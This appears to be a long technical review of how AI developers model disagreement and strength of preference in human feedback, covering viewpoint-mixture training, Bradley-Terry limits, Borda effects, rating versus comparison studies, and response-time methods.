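Li, Song and colleagues calculate how much worse a judge scores when it states one number for everyone. They use the logarithmic score, which penalizes a prediction by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual vote, in bits.

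Take the population in which half the viewers choose "content" 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The best single prediction is 50/50, which costs one bit per vote. A judge that knew each viewer's group would predict 90/10 or 10/90, at an average cost of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Pooling therefore loses about 0.53 bits per vote. If every viewer is equally likely to vote either way, pooling loses nothing, because 50/50 is the best prediction even for a judge given each voter's identity.

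Demographic labels recover only part of the loss unless they match people's views closely. Suppose each viewer has one of two labels, and 70% of those with each label belong to the corresponding group. "Content" then gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the votes under one label and 34% under the other. Predicting from the labels gives a loss of about 0.92 bits per vote. This recovers less than 0.08 of the 0.53 bits, and the rest comes from differences between people with the same label.

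### Crediting votes to hidden viewpoints

Li, Song and colleagues introduced Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO) in November 2026 to try to recover the groups. The "beliefs" in its name are shared viewpoints, such as "the river looks peaceful", rather than the private probabilities the word has meant so far.

For each question, the model first lists one to four viewpoints. It describes each one in a sentence and estimates what share of people hold it and how its holders divide among the demographic labels. The model then predicts separately how the holders of each viewpoint would vote. For the painting, it might list a peaceful view and a homesick view, each held by half the population, and predict votes of 90/10 and 10/90.

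Training compares these predictions with real votes and works out which viewpoint each vote probably came from. By Bayes' rule, the credit for a "sad" vote is proportional to a viewpoint's share times the chance that its holders say "sad". The homesick view gets

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

of the credit, and the peaceful view gets 10%. If the voter also carries a label that 70% of homesick viewers and 30% of peaceful viewers have, the homesick view's credit rises to about 95%.

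Each viewpoint's prediction then gets a logarithmic score on the votes, weighted by this credit, so a "sad" vote mostly affects the model's prediction for homesick viewers. This resembles the Dawid-Skene method, except that the hidden quantity is the voter's viewpoint instead of the correct answer.

The model makes two predictions for each viewpoint, and training compares those two only with each other. Comparing predictions across viewpoints would favour rare viewpoints, because a viewpoint with little credit receives few penalties no matter how bad its predictions are.

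The whole list receives a separate reward for how well it predicts the votes and the voters' labels, minus a small penalty for each viewpoint. Without the penalty, the model could split people into any number of groups.

A model may never produce a rare viewpoint on its own. BGPO therefore has it write extra lists after seeing four votes on the question. If 10% of people hold a viewpoint, at least one of them will be among four random voters 34% of the time. Four other votes determine the reward for each list, so copying the votes shown doesn't help. After training, the model can write lists from the question alone.

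### Results on real votes

Li, Song and colleagues tested BGPO on five collections of human judgments. The table shows results for their larger model, which has about four billion parameters. The two middle columns give the divergence between predicted and actual votes, averaged over the demographic groups (lower is better). The last column shows how much of the predictive information in people's labels the model captured.

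| Judgments | Label | Best other method | BGPO | Label information captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American opinion surveys | Political party | 0.043 | 0.024 | 56% |
| International opinion surveys | Country | 0.058 | 0.045 | 13% |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Race | 0.056 | 0.040 | 28% |
| Emotions evoked by paintings | Language | 0.316 | 0.302 | 7% |
| Beauty of photographs | Photographic experience | 0.220 | 0.203 | 3% |

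BGPO had the lowest divergence on every collection, but its advantage was much larger for text than for images. The painting results are also noisy because each painting has only a few votes in each language.

Part of the gain probably doesn't come from separating viewpoints. BGPO also predicted the pooled votes better, with a divergence of 0.020 on the American surveys, compared with 0.035 for the best alternative. In principle, a model that outputs a single number can match pooled votes perfectly, so this improvement doesn't require identifying groups. Writing out several viewpoints before answering may help the model reason. All methods used the same number of votes, but BGPO could generate more than three times as much text per question during training.

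### Different viewpoints behind the same votes

Good predictions don't show that the listed viewpoints are the real ones. In the earlier example, "content" got 66% of the votes under one label and 34% under the other. At least three descriptions, each with two opposite viewpoints of equal size, fit those figures exactly.

| How holders of a viewpoint vote | Holders with the matching label | Votes under each label | One viewer changes her answer |
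|---|---|---|---|
| 66/34 | 100% | 66/34 | 45% |
| 90/10 | 70% | 66/34 | 18% |
| 100/0 | 66% | 66/34 | 0% |

In the first description, most of the uncertainty is doubt within each viewer, while in the last, no viewer has any doubt. More votes from new people won't distinguish the three descriptions, because they only measure the 66/34 split more precisely. The penalty for long lists won't either, because all three descriptions have two viewpoints. The choice depends on which list is most plausible given the model's earlier training. Asking the same viewers again would distinguish the three descriptions, as the last column shows, but BGPO doesn't use repeated answers.

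The penalty determines the result when labels carry no information. If votes split evenly under every label, one torn viewpoint predicts them as well as two opposed ones and receives a smaller penalty. BGPO should then infer that everyone is torn, even if the population consists of two confident camps. Li, Song and colleagues left out real datasets whose labels didn't help to predict people's choices, so their tests don't cover this case.

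A synthetic test with simulated raters checked the viewpoints themselves. Each rater looks at three or four marked objects and follows a fixed rule to pick the large, metal, red or leftmost one. Only 10% of raters follow the red rule, and a rater's label matches her rule 70% of the time. BGPO assigned votes to the correct rules almost perfectly. Its divergence for the rare red rule was 0.018, compared with 0.36 for a model trained on the labels. Without the extra lists written after seeing some votes, BGPO's divergence was 0.116.

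A shorter experiment tested how much crediting votes by Bayes' rule matters. When the researchers assigned each vote by its label alone, the model's predictions became identical for all labels, so it captured none of the labels' information. When they used Bayes' rule, it captured 83% of that information.

This shows that the method can find hidden groups under favourable conditions. The same four rules apply in nearly 17,000 training scenes, so the model can learn them once and reuse them, whereas people's reasons for liking a painting differ from one painting to the next. Every simulated rater also follows her rule without hesitation, so the test can't show whether BGPO distinguishes a divided population from one made up of torn raters.

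Results on examples from real paintings are mixed. For a landscape with a ruined city, the model correctly linked awe with Arabic-speaking viewers and contentment with Chinese-speaking ones. However, it predicted that 41% of the Arabic-speaking viewers would choose awe, but 80% did. It also assigned 37% of the population a viewpoint that leads to sadness, which no viewer had chosen.

### Sets of reward functions

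Another way to represent disagreement is to train several reward functions instead of one. A reward function gives every reply a score, and developers train chatbots to produce replies with high scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies A and B, the functions that score A higher hold the same share of the total weight as the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, functions with 60% of the weight should score it higher. Developers can then use each function to train a separate chatbot with a consistent outlook across many topics.

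A small set of functions can be enough. If a researcher could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen raters, the average squared error would be at most about 0.01, the same as in a poll of 25 people. This corresponds to a typical miss of at most about 10 percentage points. Nobody can observe a rater's preferences about everything, so Halpern and colleagues add functions one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched vote shares better than the best possible single function, and the gains levelled off at around six functions.

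That standard is easy to meet, since a single function of this kind in effect predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. A judge that outputs probabilities can also predict split votes. The method also needs several votes per pair, while a judge can learn from one.

The functions need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose raters split evenly on two questions. The people who chose A on the first may all have chosen A on the second, or they may all have chosen B. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so a researcher can't tell them apart without knowing who cast which vote. Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any set of functions that matches the shares.

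They also assume that every rater has a settled preference between any two replies, so undecided raters appear to be groups with opposite preferences. BGPO's penalty can cause the opposite error, making raters who firmly disagree with each other look undecided.

### The spread of human forecasts

Stated probabilities can directly show whether everyone is torn or people are split into two confident camps. The probabilities cluster around 50% in the first case, and near 0% and 100% in the second. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use this extra information to train a model that corrects AI forecasts of real events.

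A forecasting question has only one outcome, which creates the same difficulty as a single vote. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator describes uncertainty about an event's probability with Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. They get the same score against any yes-or-no outcome because the score depends only on the mean. The calibrator therefore also learns to match the spread of human forecasts on each question.

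For Metaculus questions, that spread comes from individual forecasters. Polymarket, a betting site, provides only prices, so Dai and colleagues use the price's variation over time instead. This measures something different, since news can move a price even when traders agree.

With forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, the calibrator lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Training on outcomes alone gave 0.128, so the human forecasts added little to accuracy. About 83% of the test events didn't happen, so forecasting 17% every time would have scored 0.141. The average human forecast scored 0.061, far better than any of the models. The calibrator's uncertainty estimates were more useful, because its forecasts were usually worse where the predicted spread was wider.

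The method depends on people stating their probabilities well. When Dai and colleagues moved every human forecast in the training data halfway towards 50%, the Brier score rose from 0.126 to 0.157, which was worse than with no human forecasts. Danz and colleagues found a milder version of this distortion in their urn experiments.

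## Pairwise choices and the strength of preference

A judge model's estimate that a reply has a 70% chance of winning a vote doesn't measure how much better that reply is. Developers need some measure of that difference, because the sizes of the scores used in RLHF determine which improvements count most. They usually get these scores from the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the chance of winning a vote into a difference in value.

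### From win rates to values

If u(x) and u(y) are the logarithms of the positive scores that the Bradley-Terry model gives two items, a rater chooses x over y with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

These logarithms are the items' values, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between them.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing x | How often the rater picks y |
|---|---|---|
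| 0 | 50% | 1 time in 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 time in 3.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 time in 21 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 time in 149 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 time in 22,027 |

To estimate the difference in strength of preference from observed choices, a researcher takes the share p of choices that x wins and calculates ln(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 73% gives a difference of about 1.

The values have no natural zero. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding 100 to all of them changes no prediction. The comparisons also have to link the items. If raters compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, we can't tell from their choices how a poem's value compares with a program's, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

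The unit of value depends on how erratic the rater is. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying a rater's values and the noise in their choices by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A difference of 1 in value could therefore come from a steady rater with a mild preference or an erratic one with a strong preference.

The Bradley-Terry model infers strength of preference from how often raters are inconsistent. A perfectly consistent rater would always choose the better reply, whether it was slightly or vastly better, so even unlimited choices would reveal only the order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than perfect ones. The result requires unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form.

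Both conditions matter most for strong preferences. A few hundred votes are too few to distinguish a difference of 5 from a difference of 10, because both produce almost no reversals. Careless answers make this worse. If 2% of votes are coin flips, no reply can win more than 99% of the time on average, so no difference can appear larger than about 4.6.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of how misleading it can be to infer the strength of a preference from how often raters choose one reply over another. One pair of replies differs only by an obvious spelling mistake. In another pair, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters would choose the better reply almost every time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important.

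Developers rarely have even a few hundred votes on a pair. Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, but in the data used to train reward functions, raters typically compare each pair of replies only once (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). A reward function therefore has to estimate win rates by pooling similar pairs, as the judge models trained on single votes do.

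### Identical choices, different best models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the most preferred model if the data show only which reply is better on each prompt. Their proof needs only two prompts and two models. Model 1 gives the better reply to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better reply to a request for a poem. Dana and Eli agree on which reply is better in each case but weigh the prompts differently.

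| Person | How much better model 1 is on the medical question | How much better model 2 is on the poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Eli | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Dana and Eli choose the same reply for each prompt, so their data are identical. A training method that uses only these choices must select the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices of this kind doesn't help.

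The problem arises only if developers can't get the better reply on both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum argue that such trade-offs are common. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss improved, but 27% of the examples had a worse loss than at the start.

The proof also assumes that choices reveal only order. If Dana and Eli chose inconsistently in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, Dana would pick the worse poem about 27% of the time and almost never pick the worse medical reply, while Eli would do the opposite. Repeated choices would then distinguish them, so the theorem doesn't rule out recovering strength of preference from noisy choices. This is hard to rely on in practice because raters seldom repeat a comparison and, as the spelling example suggests, how often they reverse a choice may not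 reflect how important the difference is.

### Asking how much

Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters directly how strongly they preferred one reply to another. The raters looked at pairs of replies, mostly to everyday chatbot prompts, chose the better one, and typed the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. In some versions, they stated the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The raters gave more than 25,000 such answers. The money was hypothetical, and the researchers divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation so that people who named large sums wouldn't count for more.

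Some amounts look sensible. One rater gave 6.34 to getting a list of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message, while a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" got only 0.13. But on a small set of shared examples, the raters agreed only about 67% of the time. Only one rater judged each pair in the training data, so a large amount may reflect one person's taste. The raters said giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing.

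Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO so that the difference between two replies' implied scores had to match the stated amount. On held-out pairs, this cut the squared error in predicting the amounts by 56% compared with ordinary DPO. Some improvement was likely, since only the modified method had trained on amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the amounts don't follow the logistic curve. This is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, because that model describes the noise in choices about a given pair, not how strengths vary across thousands of pairs.

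A better test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which whole model they preferred. Across 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for choices alone. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In those, the amounts led to an acceptable model 92% of the time and the choices 33%. (In a tie, either model was acceptable.)

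Training a full chatbot on the human data gave less clear results. The table compares the two methods on held-out pairs and on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Claude judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the reply the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
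| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts seem to have made the model respond more to substance and less to style, as intended. But both methods favoured the preferred reply barely more often than chance, and the results have no error bars. With a different training setting, the gain on that measure was much larger, from 50% to 65%. The experiment supports the idea that strength of preference changes what a model learns, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

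### When raters want different things

The theorem concerns a single person's preferences. Pooling votes from people who disagree creates another problem. Suppose 60% of raters favour reply A by 3, and the other 40% favour reply B by 10. Nearly all the votes for A come from the first group, so A's share is about

0.6 × 95.3% ≈ 57%.

But B's average value is higher, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would put A ahead by about 0.29.

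Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain that single votes from many people reveal each reply's average chance of winning, and that the reply with the higher chance can have the lower average value. This happens because the logistic curve flattens. A rater who favours a reply by 3 already chooses it 95% of the time, so favouring it by 10 can add less than 5 percentage points.

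Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to leave this information out. The omission is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grants.

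Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with many replies, and every pair equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of votes a reply wins against the others. At the best fit, each reply's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, since otherwise adjusting that reply's value would improve the fit. A reply with a higher value has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so the order of the values must match the order of the wins.

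The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. Suppose three of five raters rank three replies A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B wins with seven points to A's six, although most raters prefer A.

| Reply | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
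| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count. B may be a good compromise, because every rater ranks it first or second, while two rank A last. However, B has the highest count only because it beats C by a wide margin. If C rarely came up, A would have the highest fitted value. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever Bradley-Terry can't match the choice probabilities exactly, the fitted values depend on which pairs the researcher samples. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting finds the closest match to those probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that come up more often.

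The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' values vary around the average in the same way for every reply. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about most other advice. *Distributional Preference Learning* also proves that no method can always recover the order of average values from such votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real reward functions only approximate the Borda ranking, because they are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalize to new replies.

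In the worst case, pooling votes can deliver much less average value than the best achievable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value a method delivers. Values lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in value. When β is 5, a rater who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. At that β, if each person votes once, every method has some population for which the best achievable average value is at least 2.5 times what the method delivers.

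RLHF's worst case is at least about twice this bound when β is large. Because RLHF keeps the chatbot close to its starting version, its worst case can grow exponentially with β. The method from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average, and its worst case matches the lower bound. These figures describe the least favourable populations, so a typical loss could be much smaller.

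It isn't obvious that a chatbot should maximize average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could let a small group with strong views decide how the chatbot behaves. Adding up values also requires a common scale, but each rater's Bradley-Terry values are scaled by the noise in that rater's own choices. Someone who favours B by 10 may choose more consistently than someone who favours A by 3, without caring more.

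If average value is the goal, asking each person about the same pair repeatedly would help. With q = 1 − p, a rater's strength of preference is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

Aiyer and Shao construct an estimate that, on average, recovers the first d terms of this sum from d votes. With one vote, it recovers only the margin p − q. They prove that the number of repeats needed to rank models correctly grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method, which averages each person's best-fitting value within fixed limits, needs a number of repeats at least proportional to 1/Δ².

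But in the example with a 60/40 split, their estimate would put B ahead only after about 50 votes from each person, because someone who favours B by 10 almost never votes against it. In an early Chatbot Arena dataset, users cast fewer than three votes each on average, rarely on the same pair. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of how strong a preference is in a single choice, such as how long the person took to make it.

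### Ratings or comparisons

A rater can show strength of preference by giving one reply a 5 and another a 2, but people use rating scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists each score 50 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, the specialists compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

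| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts' rankings (1 = identical) | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Correlation of one expert's ranking with the full panel's | 0.791 | 0.860 |
| Correlation of three experts' ranking with the full panel's | 0.910 | 0.947 |
| Total expert time | about 7 hours | about 108 hours |

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they scored them. One reason is that some experts were more generous than others, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. Experts also differed in how often they gave a 1 or a 5, from 10% of the time to 81%. Comparisons avoid these differences in how experts use the scale. However, the experts compared the paintings after studying and scoring them, which may also have increased agreement.

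Zhao and colleagues describe one expert's comparisons as similar in reliability to three experts' ratings. But one expert's comparisons took about seven hours, as long as all 15 experts' ratings combined. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total and correlated more strongly with their panel's ranking. This evidence is rough, because each method was measured against the panel's ranking from that same method, but it suggests collecting ratings from more people first if expert time is limited.

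The number of pairs accounted for most of the time, since a single comparison took about as long as rating a single painting. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small study of art ratings, comparisons were substantially faster than direct ratings. They improved agreement for some raters and reduced it for others.

Comparisons can't show whether the best painting in a set is excellent or merely the least bad. Zhao and colleagues solved this by picking a few paintings that experts consistently rated around 2, 3 or 4 on a five-point scale, and using them to anchor the ranking from comparisons to that scale. With the anchors, scores from two ranking methods differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. The anchors put the scores on a common scale, but they don't show that a step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5.

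Mixing the two formats can also save effort when the goal is to find the best few items. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proposes starting mostly with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and shifting to comparisons as the strongest items emerge. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, and comparing the two worst items does little to identify the best. A few quick ratings can eliminate most weak items, but they don't separate two strong ones well, so comparisons are most useful there.

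One method chooses each question by how much it should reduce serious selection mistakes, relative to the effort it takes. Learning that all the items are better than expected doesn't count as a benefit, because it doesn't change which ones are best. The method beat the few existing alternatives in simulations, but the simulated raters followed the assumed model, and real raters may be less predictable.

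### When order is enough

The strength of a preference may not matter for many purposes. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward function only has to rank replies correctly, because any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the best reply the same. They therefore suggest that developers can replace Bradley-Terry with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a reply won its comparison.

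Knowing the order of preference is enough when a system generates several replies to one prompt and shows the user the best one. It is often enough even for choosing between whole models. In Whitfill and Slocum's test with three prompts, choices alone led to an acceptable model 83% of the time.

When a chatbot's replies vary, judging it requires knowing how much better one reply is than another, not just which is better. Suppose a prompt has a good reply, a mediocre one and a harmful one. Chatbot A always gives the mediocre reply, while chatbot B gives the good reply half the time and the harmful one half the time. If the three replies are worth 10, 6 and 0, A is better, with an average of 6 against 5. If they are worth 10, 4 and 0, B is better, with an average of 5 against 4. The order of the replies is the same in both cases, so comparisons that reveal only order can't determine which chatbot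 to prefer.

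## Response times as a sign of strength

A rater who picks a reply within a second probably prefers it more strongly than one who hesitates for ten. Recording the delay is easy and requires no extra effort from the rater, and it might supply some of the information about strength that a single choice leaves out. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product they see. Their choices are nearly all the same, but a quick skip suggests a clear lack of interest, while a slow one suggests temptation.

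### The drift-diffusion model

To infer strength from response times, a researcher needs a response rule that predicts time as well as choice. The usual one is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 as a theory of memory retrieval and psychologists now apply to many kinds of two-way choice.

The model treats a decision between items x and y as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for x pushes the total up and evidence for y pushes it down. The rater chooses x when the total reaches a boundary b, and y when it reaches −b. On average the total moves by v per unit of time, where v is how much more the rater values x than y. Random noise, with a variance of 1 after one unit of time, also moves the total, so the rater sometimes chooses the item she values less. A cautious rater has a high b because she wants more evidence before choosing.

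The chance of choosing x is

1/(1 + e^(−2bv)),

and the average time to a decision is

(b/v) × tanh(bv),

or b² when v is zero. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with 2bv as the difference in value.

If a choice of x counts as +1 and a choice of y as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv). Dividing this by the average response time gives v/b, the strength of preference divided by the rater's caution. The table shows this for a boundary of b = 1.

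| v | Chance of choosing x | Average choice | Average time | Average choice ÷ average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5 |

The last two rows correspond to Bradley-Terry differences of 5 and 10, which a few hundred votes can't tell apart, but the average time falls by half from one to the other. If the model held exactly and the boundary were known, 20 timed answers on each pair would usually distinguish them. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also concludes, more generally, that response times add the most information when preferences are strong and little when the options are nearly tied.

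Response times can also separate strength from caution. A rater with v = 2 and b = 1 chooses x 98% of the time, and so does a more cautious rater with v = 1 and b = 2. But the first takes 0.48 time units on average, and the second takes 1.93. Choices alone determine only the product of b and v, while choices and times together determine both values.

To compare different people's strengths, we still have to assume that everyone's evidence is equally noisy, because doubling a rater's v, b and noise together would change neither her choices nor her response times.

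### One timed choice from each rater

When people want different things, pooling their votes can rank the wrong reply first, and asking everyone the same question dozens of times is rarely practical. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single choice from each of many anonymous raters, together with its response time, is enough to find their average preference. The proof assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that all raters have the same boundary.

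Take the earlier example in which 60% of raters favour reply A by 3 and the other 40% favour reply B by 10. With a boundary of 1, this means a v of 1.5 for the first group and −5 for the second. The average is

0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.1,

so B is better on average, yet A gets 57% of the votes. A population in which everyone favoured A very slightly, with a v of 0.14, would also give A 57%. The votes can't distinguish these populations, although their averages have opposite signs.

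Dividing the average choice by the average time works only when all raters have the same v, so it doesn't help here. For the mixed population it gives 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32, which still puts A ahead.

Echenique and colleagues instead weight each choice by its response time before averaging. The weight is roughly b/t − 1/b for quick answers, where b is the boundary and t is the response time, and falls towards zero for slow ones. With a boundary of 1, the weights are as follows.

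| Time taken | Weight of the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

This is the only smooth weighting for which a rater's average weighted choice equals v, whatever her v is. Because this holds for each rater, the weighted average over any mixture of raters equals their mean v. In the example, choices by the 60% group get an average weight of about 1.7 and those by the 40% group about 5, so the weighted average is −1.1. If the boundary is known, one answer from each of about 50 raters would typically put the estimate two standard errors below zero. Without response times, Aiyer and Shao's method needs about 50 votes from each person.

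The weights depend on b, which the researcher doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers. Over a very short time, noise moves the total much further than v does, so the rarity of very fast answers depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. They average e^(−λt) over all the answers, using a large λ so that almost everything but the fastest answers drops out. If L(λ) is this average, then

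−ln L(λ)/√(2λ)

approaches b as λ grows. The approach is slow, so they compare two values of λ and use

(ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ))/√(2λ),

which cancels most of the error. For raters with v = 0.5 and b = 1, and unlimited data, the first formula gives 0.89 at λ = 25 and the second gives 0.999. With real samples both are noisier, since a few very fast answers determine the result.

In simulations with several distributions of preferences, the timed method's error kept shrinking as data accumulated, while the choice-only method's error stopped falling even though it had the true boundary. The simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these results confirm the mathematics but do not show that people behave the same way.

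In a test on real choices, 98 people repeatedly chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues estimated each person's preferences from all of their roughly 140 choices and averaged the results. They then tried to recover that average from random samples of the answers, without knowing who had given which. They measured success by cosine similarity, which compares directions and is 1 for a perfect match. The choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, while the timed method reached 0.998 with 5,000 answers. These scores correspond to errors of about 6.5 and 3.6 degrees.

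The improvement is real but small, and the task had only two features, the amount of money and the length of the delay. The target is also imperfect because it averages Bradley-Terry estimates, which are proportional to b times v and so give cautious people too much weight.

### Using only the order of the times

*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that, among similar comparisons by the same rater, faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method doesn't depend on the exact relation between time and strength. It also doesn't mistake a rater's general slowness for weak preferences, because it never compares her times with anyone else's.

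Suppose a rater made two comparisons, the first faster than the second. Let s₁ and s₂ be the reward function's estimates of how much better the chosen reply was in each. Training maximizes

e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

The ones in the formula stand for an imaginary comparison between equally good replies, which always ranks last. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the product is 0.49. If s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 2, it is 0.22. Training therefore pushes the reward function to give the chosen reply the higher score in both comparisons, with a wider gap where the rater was faster. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

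On simulated data, this method matched Bradley-Terry's final results with 61–83% as many comparisons. Each full training set had only 50 comparisons, and a formula or a simulated drift-diffusion process supplied all the response times. With times from the drift-diffusion process, accuracy improved modestly, from 76.3% to 77.7%.

In the simulations, the comparisons came in five groups with different typical speeds, like five raters who work at different paces. Ranking all the times together, without adjusting for these differences, lowered accuracy to 69.9%, which was worse than not using times at all.

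The method did badly with real response times. MultiPref, the dataset that Huang and colleagues used to study rater quality, records how long each rater spent on each comparison. *ResponseRank* trained reward functions on it, matching comparisons by rater and by length of text. It also tested three substitutes for time: the rater's stated strength of preference, the level of agreement among four raters, and a random order. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward function scores good replies above bad ones.

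| Sign of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated as slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 |

Real response times were no more useful than a random order. Accuracy on held-out MultiPref comparisons was also almost equal, at 72.4% with real times and 72.2% with a random order.

Agreement among raters gave the best result but required more human work, because the agreement score used four raters' choices on each pair, while the Bradley-Terry model learned from only one. The gain shows that the training method can use a good sign of strength, but a developer who has only one answer per pair can't measure agreement.

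One likely reason for the failure is that MultiPref's recorded times cover more than the choice. Raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, said how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. A rater with a strong preference might choose at once and then spend two minutes explaining why.

### Evidence from real response times

The most encouraging human evidence comes from choices about food. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) used data from 42 people who chose between simple gambles. Each option contained two foods, and the participant would receive one of them at random. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, then tested it on people left out of training.

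| Earlier choices shown | Accuracy without times | Accuracy with times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The response times came from real people, and the advantage grew as the model saw more of each person's choices. But some of the advantage may come from the different training targets, since one version learned to predict choices and the other learned to predict choices divided by response times.

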